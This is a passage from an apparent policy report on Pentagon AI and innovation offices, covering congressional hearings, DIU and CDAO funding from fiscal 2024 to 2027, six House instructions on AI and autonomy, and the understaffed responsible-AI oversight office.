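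The members of House Armed Services were questioning the right witnesses but had few figures to ask them about, because they did not yet have the full fiscal 2026 budget.

In the June report on their bill, House appropriators credited the department with "significant progress" and noted that a review of the innovation offices was under way (Maher, 2025, *House appropriators reveal defense innovation review*). Michael Duffey, LaPlante's successor, told the House Armed Services Committee on July 23 that the department must change how it delivers weapons, with speed and scale among the aims (Department of Defense, 2025, *DOD Seeks to Deliver Innovative Capability at Speed, Scale*).

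Emil Michael told a House Armed Services subcommittee on May 14, 2026, that DIU, the CDAO and the Strategic Capabilities Office, which looks for new uses for existing weapons, now reported to him, according to Rev's *Military Innovation Hearing*. A January 2026 memo had set out the reorganization. Michael (2026) noted in *Science and Technology Posture* that Owen West, the new director of DIU, and Cameron Stanley, the CDAO, testified beside him.

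The hearing was probably members' best chance of the year to publicly question the people in charge of military AI. It lasted about 74 minutes, judging by the length of the Department of War's video *DOW Leaders Testify to House on Tech, Innovation* (2026). The appropriations subcommittee had questioned Hegseth about the same budget two days earlier.

The change partly undid an earlier reform of DIU. In April 2023 Austin had taken the unit out of Shyu's office and made its director report to him, so that the small organization could get the services' attention. Three years later the department put it back under the research chief. Both arrangements are defensible. Reporting to the Secretary helps a DIU director overrule a reluctant service, while a single technology chief can stop several offices from testing similar products for the same customer. But DIU was already under the research chief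 in 2022, when Shyu had to explain its weak budget to Moulton, so moving it back does not by itself strengthen its case for funding.

### Where the explanations conflict

West gave the most basic explanation for slow adoption. He told House Armed Services that the Pentagon "has long favored quality over quantity" in weapons, on the theory that expensive technology beats large numbers (West, 2026, in *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*). If he is right, the delays that Shyu and LaPlante described partly result from this preference. A service that prefers a few excellent aircraft will be slow to write a requirement for thousands of cheap drones, however good the contracting rules are. The preference could also explain why the department kept requesting so little money for DIU.

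LaPlante's account of Ukraine supports this view. If the department can contract well in an emergency, its contracting officers are not always the obstacle. This conflicts somewhat with Phelan's 2025 complaint about the Navy's contracting staff, but LaPlante was discussing urgent purchases with strong political backing and extra money, while Phelan was describing a year's routine work. The two accounts are mostly compatible if contracts move quickly only when they have priority. In that case, an AI project without a senior sponsor would go through the routine process Phelan described, even if the emergency process was available.

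The officials disagree more seriously about whether reorganizing the offices will help. Michael's new structure is based on the assumption that scattered responsibility is a large part of the problem. Shyu's difficulty was when she arrived, and West complained about what the services want to buy. Michael can direct DIU and the CDAO, but the Army, Navy and Air Force still write most of the requirements and budget for most of the equipment. He can end duplication among his own offices fairly soon. Getting a service to give up part of an aircraft program to pay for AI software is much harder, and he would probably need the Secretary's support.

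Shyu's experience also suggests judging the new structure by the fiscal 2028 request, the first that Michael, West and Stanley could influence from the beginning. The January 2026 memo came too late to shape much of the fiscal 2027 request, which the department had been preparing for months.

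## What money and instructions followed

In June 2023, after that spring's hearings, House appropriators proposed just over $1 billion for the Defense Innovation Unit, about nine times its existing budget. Congress had raised that budget from $43 million to $112 million the year before, and the Biden administration wanted $120 million for fiscal 2024, according to the American Institute of Physics report *Appropriators Square Off Over Defense Innovation Reform*. The final agreement provided most of the money the House committee had proposed but replaced the committee's instructions for spending it.

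### What the House wanted to buy

The House Appropriations Committee wanted DIU to build a "hedge portfolio" of many cheap systems, based on commercial technology, that would supplement traditional weapons. The committee's report on its bill, *Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2024* (2023), put the cost at $1,033,064,000 and gave DIU one to three years to get the systems to troops. Its examples included low-cost drones, satellites and munitions, computing and sensor equipment, and "artificial intelligence agents and users".

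The portfolio was a hedge against the risk that an enemy might destroy existing weapons or cut off their supplies. It was also a hedge against a defense industry with too few companies and too little capacity. The committee had watched Ukraine fight with unconventional weapons from unconventional suppliers and wanted the Pentagon to be able to do the same. It also hoped private investment would reduce the cost to taxpayers, but that benefit is less certain because investors who pay to develop a drone expect to earn the money back when the government buys it.

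DIU was to work with one lead office in each military service. The committee also recommended $220 million for DIU to help the combatant commands, which run operations in each region, try early versions of the new systems. For example, a command might hire a drone service from a company before anyone had settled the final design.

The House's most unusual proposal was to put $649.8 million into "budget activity eight", a category originally meant for software. It lets an office pay for research, purchases and operations from one account instead of three, and the House wanted to extend that flexibility to some hardware.

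Calvert was enthusiastic about the flexibility, saying it gave Beck, then new at DIU, "discretion to use that money for just about anything he wants", according to DefenseScoop's *HAC-D chair wants to give new DIU director more flexibility*. This is in some tension with his warning in February 2023 that the subcommittee would not write blank checks. The committee addressed this by asking for a lot of reporting, including a spending plan within 90 days of the bill becoming law and quarterly updates on every project's costs, milestones and risks.

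### Why the Senate disagreed

Senate appropriators proposed only a small increase for DIU. They argued that the department already had enough legal authority to buy technology flexibly. Their bill included more than $1.2 billion for existing funds that help prototypes mature. They also pointed to about $2 billion a year in small-business research programs, which they considered underused.

Senators' larger worry was control. AIP reported that they feared faster buying would bypass safeguards against waste and rising costs, and that spreading authority among innovation offices would weaken the officials who normally run acquisition. The Senate's argument about control is stronger than its argument about money, because small-business research grants do not fund bulk purchases of finished products.

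The two committees also disagreed about the Office of Strategic Capital, which the department had created to help companies get loans for scaling up important technologies. The House proposed the full $99 million requested and explicit authority to lend. Senate appropriators offered the office nothing, because they thought the department first had to request that authority formally. They proposed a $20 million pilot with public-private partnerships instead.

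The House committee itself had doubts about whether DIU could spend a billion dollars well. It wrote that it was unclear whether the department was properly staffing, organizing or funding its innovation offices, and it ordered a report on DIU's staff, hiring speed and facilities. The late budget made the job harder. DIU received its money more than five months into the fiscal year, although Beck said in April 2024 that he did not foresee trouble spending it, according to C4ISRNET's *Defense Innovation Unit prepares to execute 800 million funding boost* (2024).

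On June 20, with less than four months left in the fiscal year, the unit announced that it was beginning to allocate the money (Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU Announces Strategic Allocation of 2024 Budget* (2024)). Research money normally stays available for two years, so DIU did not have to commit all of it by September. But Beck's assurance was about speed, and allocating money quickly does not show that the projects were good.

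### What DIU received

The final agreement added $841.8 million to DIU's accounts, according to the *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Ms. Granger* (2024) in the Congressional Record. Kay Granger chaired the full House Appropriations Committee at the time. The addition included $589.4 million for fielding, or getting finished technology to troops, and $131.9 million for prototypes. The increase plus the original request matches the $946.5 million total that Defense Daily reported.

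Other published totals differ because DIU's money is spread over several accounts:

| Source | Fiscal 2023, $ millions | Fiscal 2024, $ millions |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceNews | 107 | 945 |
| C4ISRNET | 191 | 983 |

SpaceNews used a narrower count. C4ISRNET's *Defense Innovation Unit would get major funding boost in spending bill* included more of the accounts that support the unit and is the source of the widely reported increase of nearly $800 million. DIU also uses the $983 million total. On either count, DIU's final funding was much closer to the House's figure than to the administration's request or the Senate's small increase, which is good evidence that House appropriators were responsible for most of the growth.

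The Senate's concerns are easier to see in the instructions. The agreement replaced all four sections of the House report that described the hedge portfolio. In their place, negotiators wrote that innovation "should enhance, not undermine" sound financial and acquisition practices. They wanted DIU to work closely with the services' requirements, buying and budget officials. In a separate passage on budget reform, they urged caution about loosening financial controls while the department was failing its audits.

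Calvert won part of the argument over flexibility. The House Appropriations Committee said in its summary of the final law that combatant commanders would get new technology through DIU fielding and budget activity eight.

The same summary listed an increase for APFIT, which pays for first production runs, but did not give the amount. Calvert had championed the program's creation. Because APFIT is in the procurement part of the bill, it can help a company that has finished its research but does not yet have a place in a service's procurement budget. A large DIU fielding budget would address much the same gap, although APFIT is meant for products that are ready to manufacture.

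Negotiators also provided more than $200 million for Replicator, the drone effort, which the department had announced after the House committee finished its report.

### Later budgets

For fiscal 2025, the House committee proposed more than $1.3 billion for the Defense Innovation Unit and related efforts. Congress instead passed a full-year continuing resolution, so the proposed amount never reached a final funding table, and no joint explanatory statement gave force to the committee's new instructions.

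In August 2025, the department moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). The officer had previously reported to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. Two months before the move, the House's fiscal 2026 report had noted the review of innovation offices but had not decided its outcome.

For fiscal 2027, the House committee's priorities include DIU, APFIT and the Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network. The network would enlist commercial factories that could switch to military production in a crisis, much as the older Civil Reserve Air Fleet lets the military use airlines' planes. It would add production capacity, which more money for prototypes cannot do, and a proven drone is of limited use in a long war if manufacturers can't make enough copies.

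The Senate has become more willing to spend on newcomers since 2023. Its fiscal 2027 bill includes $1.9 billion for munitions from new entrants, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, while the House has $836 million for low-cost munitions. The two committees may define the category differently, but the difference is large. The Senate bill still provides far more, $40.6 billion, for new multiyear contracts on nine established missiles, including Tomahawk and the SM-6.

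The Senate bill also moves nearly $69 billion the administration had requested as one-time mandatory spending into regular annual funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee argued that progress depends on steady increases and that one-time infusions of cash are not enough. Calvert had made a similar complaint to Hegseth in May. The type of funding can affect whether a new supplier finds it worthwhile to build a factory, because a single large order gives it little reason to expect another.

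The House bill, H.R. 9495, is still awaiting a final agreement. The Senate Appropriations Committee's text, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), is a draft dated November 15, nearly five months after the House committee approved its version. Talks over defense spending were continuing on November 23, according to *Appropriations Update* (2026), a newsletter from the lobbying firm Brumidi Group. Daniels noted in *FY 2027 Defense Funding* (2026) that Congress also has reconciliation legislation to consider.

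### Six instructions on AI, data and autonomy

Congress finished the fiscal 2024 bill, so that year's report is a useful example of what happens to report language. The final agreement kept the instructions in the House and Senate reports in force unless it addressed them differently.

The table follows six House instructions. Where a deadline is in days, the count started when the bill became law.

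| What the House ordered | Who had to do it | Deadline | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a lead office for commercial innovation and plan its staff and funding | Each service secretary | 60 days | Kept in new wording |
| Submit a hedge spending plan with ten candidate projects | DIU director | 90 days | Replaced by a broader report due in 120 days |
| Plan a secure website where Congress could see DIU project data | CDAO | 60 days | Dropped |
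| Set goals and measures for adopting AI and automation, and forecast staff savings | Secretary of Defense | 120 days | Kept |
| Explain how offices would divide work on digital practices, including engineering and testing | CDAO, with six other officials | 120 days | Kept by default |
| Plan how to turn drone "wingmen" for fighter jets into a funded program | Secretary of the Air Force | With the fiscal 2025 request | Kept by default |

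"Kept by default" means that the agreement's innovation section did not change the instruction, so it remained in force unless a later passage changed it.

Negotiators somewhat strengthened the lead-office instruction. They dropped the House's name for the offices, Non-traditional Innovation Fielding Enterprises, but asked each service to identify the budget and procedural obstacles that kept useful technology from reaching troops. They changed the DIU instruction more. The new report had to cover the unit's staffing and the projects it was starting in fiscal 2024, but no longer had to present ten candidates for a hedge portfolio.

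The website would have let members and their staff follow DIU's spending almost as it happened. The House wanted it partly in exchange for giving DIU more freedom. Negotiators kept much of the money and some of the freedom but dropped the website. They also replaced the House's quarterly project reports with the single 120-day report, so Congress got less information than Calvert's committee had wanted.

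House appropriators backed the instruction on AI adoption with two funding proposals. They wanted to cut almost $1.1 billion from the civilian workforce, arguing that AI and automation could replace manual office work. They also wanted to freeze a planned incentive fund for civilian employees until the department delivered its plan. The final agreement kept the plan and removed the freeze. The House's claim about savings is hard to judge from the report because the committee proposed the cut before it had the department's forecast of how many jobs the technology could replace.

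The most detailed instruction on autonomy covered drone wingmen, officially called Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The Air Force had to explain how its plans for using the aircraft matched the autonomy it could get, or how it would manage without that autonomy. The committee feared that refining the concept would delay technology that was already available. The deadline was tied to the fiscal 2025 budget request, which the administration submitted in March 2024, so it had already passed when Congress reached the final agreement later that month.

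Final agreements can also add instructions that neither chamber's report contained. Negotiators told the Deputy Secretary of Defense to brief the two defense appropriations subcommittees on Replicator within 60 days. The briefing had to cover how the military would use each type of drone and the cost of sustaining it through fiscal 2029. A separate report, due in 90 days, had to give examples of companies that had already demonstrated suitable drones.

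### Did the hearings prompt any of this?

The House committee cited Ukraine, DIU's new reporting line and the department's slow adoption of technology as reasons for its six instructions. It did not cite a witness's answer as the reason for any of them. AIP reported that the hedge idea had come largely from Michael Brown, DIU's previous director, and Rear Admiral Lorin Selby, the Navy's research chief, who had promoted it the year before. Brown called the House proposal a "huge start", although he thought a full portfolio would need more money. The committee also thanked industry and think tanks for their input, and some of those conversations probably mattered more than the public hearings.

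The closest link between the hearings and what followed concerns budgeting in general. Calvert warned about blank checks before the fiscal 2024 request arrived. In the June report, his committee wrote that it had told the department before the request to justify its funding clearly, but that the department had not done so for many programs. The committee recommended about $20 billion in program reductions. The warning in the report matches Calvert's public remarks, but the committee may also have delivered it privately. The reductions covered late and overpriced programs as well as poorly explained ones.

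Sometimes the instruction came before the hearing. In June 2023, the House Appropriations Committee cut the number of Navy hypersonic missiles it would fund because of failed tests, and it ordered the research chief to produce a new hypersonics plan. Calvert raised the failures with Navy leaders ten months later. Negotiators ordered the Replicator briefing on March 22, 2024, and it was still due when Calvert praised the program at the Navy hearing on April 10. The House requested a Replicator plan in the fiscal 2025 bill after that hearing, but Congress had already been asking for similar information.

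Cole pressed General Brown about the E-7 radar plane at a hearing in April 2024, and the fiscal 2027 House bill restored the plane's funding. Cole's questions were consistent with the committee's position, but they do not explain the timing. House appropriators had already proposed $200 million in 2023 to speed up deliveries. The 2026 money came after department leaders signaled that they intended to continue the program, according to *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27* (Insinna, 2026).

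### The responsible-AI office

None of the six instructions required the department to show that an AI system was safe or that a person would remain in control of it. The House committee wanted more money for the CDAO to test autonomous vehicles in simulations. Such tests could reveal dangerous behavior, but the committee said its concern was that the department did not clearly describe the cost and usefulness of these systems.

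The department had its own program for this, called Responsible AI. In 2022 it set out 64 lines of work for putting its ethical principles into practice. The CDAO leads the program and writes guidance, while the services and agencies do most of the work on individual systems. But the office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, according to GAO findings reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

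The department reported 378 uses of AI that same month. Three people could not examine them all closely, though the shortage is somewhat less severe than this comparison suggests because the services are supposed to have their own responsible-AI staff. The vacancies matter most for work that only a central office can do, such as settling disagreements between services or noticing problems that several of them share. GAO found weaknesses in that work too, and recommended that the CDAO define roles in the forum where officials discuss these issues and decide how often it should meet.

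The department was also changing what "responsible" meant. Its January 2026 AI strategy called for models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications, and it strongly emphasized speed. Filling the seven vacant positions would give the office more capacity but would not settle which limits the staff should enforce.

The Senate Armed Services Committee ordered the GAO review in its report on the fiscal 2025 authorization bill. GAO recommended that the CDAO address the staffing shortage and that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI. In 2023, House appropriators asked DIU to account for its staffing and hiring speed, and the final agreement kept that request. They could give a similar instruction for the responsible-AI office.
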